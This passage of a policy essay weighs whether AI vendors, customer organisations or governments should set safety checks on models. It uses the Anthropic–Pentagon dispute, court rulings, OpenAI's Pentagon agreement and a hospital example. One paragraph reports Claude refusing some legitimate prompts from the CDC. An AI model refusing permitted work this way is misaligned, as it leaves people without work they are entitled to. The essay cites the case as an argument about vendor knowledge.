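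The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could stop a military request, though the word "veto" suggests it could. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. Anthropic also couldn't read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Apart from any refusals the model had learned in training, the department already had a technical opt-out, and the parties were arguing over what the department would promise.

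They also disagreed about exceptions. According to an under secretary, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The department described this as giving Anthropic a role in approving operations. Its worry is understandable, since a military unit may not have time to wait for a phone call. An exception agreed in advance would avoid the delay, but Anthropic would then have to define it before knowing the circumstances.

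On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to separate court cases.

The district court in California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. It also found that the designation under the first law was arbitrary. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

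On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case remained open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample to predict from.

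The rulings concern what the government may do to a vendor whose terms it rejects, not who should set a model's limits. Even the California court, which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, said the department was free to choose another vendor.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that allows use "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around the model. It provides the model only through the cloud, where it can run and update its classifiers, and it keeps staff with security clearances involved.

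OpenAI listed three uses it wouldn't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. On March 2, it announced an additional clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI also criticised other labs for removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism fits Claude Gov as the California court later described it.

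If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon rejected a vendor that could only object to a use and accepted one that can technically block it. The two parts of the agreement could also conflict. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, OpenAI's discretion implies that the block stands, but the department could argue that the contract entitles it to an answer. The excerpts OpenAI published contain no rule for which part takes precedence in this case.

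The California order, relying on a press report, describes an internal memo in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His criticism is weak evidence about the safeguards because he was a competitor who had just lost the same customer. OpenAI's description of its own safeguards is also weak evidence, and outsiders can't check either account by testing the system because it is classified.

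### The case for vendors

Vendors have a good claim to set checks against rare but severe harm because they have tested the model and can compare misuse across many customers. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing how its models fail and weren't meant to second-guess the military's expertise.

The people at risk are often outsiders who have no contract with the tenant. Suppose a vendor lets 10,000 tenants waive its check for biological weapons, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of having a dangerous user or a stolen key. The chance that this happens to at least one tenant in a given year is about 63%. Each tenant could reasonably consider its own risk negligible, but only the vendor can add up the risks across all tenants.

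A vendor often doesn't know why someone is asking. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose job is to study dangerous diseases. A vendor also loses little from a single mistaken refusal, and it may have commercial reasons for a restriction. Critics suspected such reasons were behind Fable 5's limits on AI development.

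Anthropic's supporters could answer that the company worked with the government to fix the CDC's problem, so a vendor can keep the final say and still make exceptions. That argument works for a customer as important as the CDC, but it is less convincing for a small company like the startup whose application Microsoft rejected as "Unmanaged".

### The case for tenants

The hospital knows who reads its summaries, and its staff notice at once when a filter blocks a harmless note. The hospital also answers to its patients if something goes wrong. OpenAI's terms make zero-retention customers responsible for their users' conduct, and it seems unfair to give customers that responsibility without letting them choose the checks.

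The main difficulty is that the customer may be the source of the misuse. Under Anthropic's new system, flags go to the customer's own staff. If a senior manager is misusing the model, the person who receives the flag may work for that manager and prefer to ignore it.

A defender of tenants could point out that the vendor's classifiers and enforcement keep running, so the customer's staff aren't the only safeguard against misuse the vendor can recognise. But that doesn't help a patient whose name appears in the wrong summary, because only the hospital knows who was supposed to read it. Tenants also won't always put patients first just because they are responsible for them. A hospital under financial pressure might turn off a slow check and hope that nothing happens.

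### The case for governments

Voters do not elect Anthropic's executives or a hospital's managers. A legislature, by contrast, debates its rules in public, courts can review them, and the next legislature can repeal them. Trump and Hegseth made a version of this argument when they said that elected leaders, rather than technology executives, should decide how the military fights.

But the Pentagon was also the customer, and it was asking a vendor to remove limits on the Pentagon's own conduct. A psychiatry project that approved its own exceptions would have the same conflict of interest, with far less at stake. The California court's finding of retaliation makes it harder to trust the executive branch as a neutral judge of a vendor's checks.

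The best reply is that Congress, rather than the Pentagon, could write limits on military AI that bind both the Pentagon and its vendors, and courts could enforce them. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date supports this, since updating the law is Congress's job. Until Congress does so, "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the old law does. Legislation is also slow and general. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave each developer to choose its own checks, and it is hard to see how a statute could set a classifier's threshold when the company may replace the classifier within months.

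### Three checks at the hospital

The tenant has the best claim to set the self-harm filter on psychiatric summaries. A vendor can't easily tell that the reader is a psychiatrist, and a legislature has no reason to choose between "medium" and "high" on Microsoft's scale. A looser filter adds little risk for anyone outside the hospital. But the psychiatrists shouldn't decide alone, because their project benefits while the security team has to deal with any misuse.

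Masking patients' names is different because patients have no part in writing the policy and can't easily take their records elsewhere. The law should set the minimum protection, and the hospital should choose the detector and threshold, since it can test them on its own notes. The vendor can offer a detector but has no good reason to stop the hospital from using a stricter one.

Suppose the hospital's poison specialist keeps triggering the vendor's biology classifier. The hospital knows the specialist is honest, but someone who stole the specialist's key could endanger people who were never the hospital's patients. The vendor should decide whether to loosen this check, using the hospital's evidence about who is asking and why. The vendor's review could take weeks, and a poisoned patient may have only hours, so the hospital also needs a poison centre the specialist can phone.
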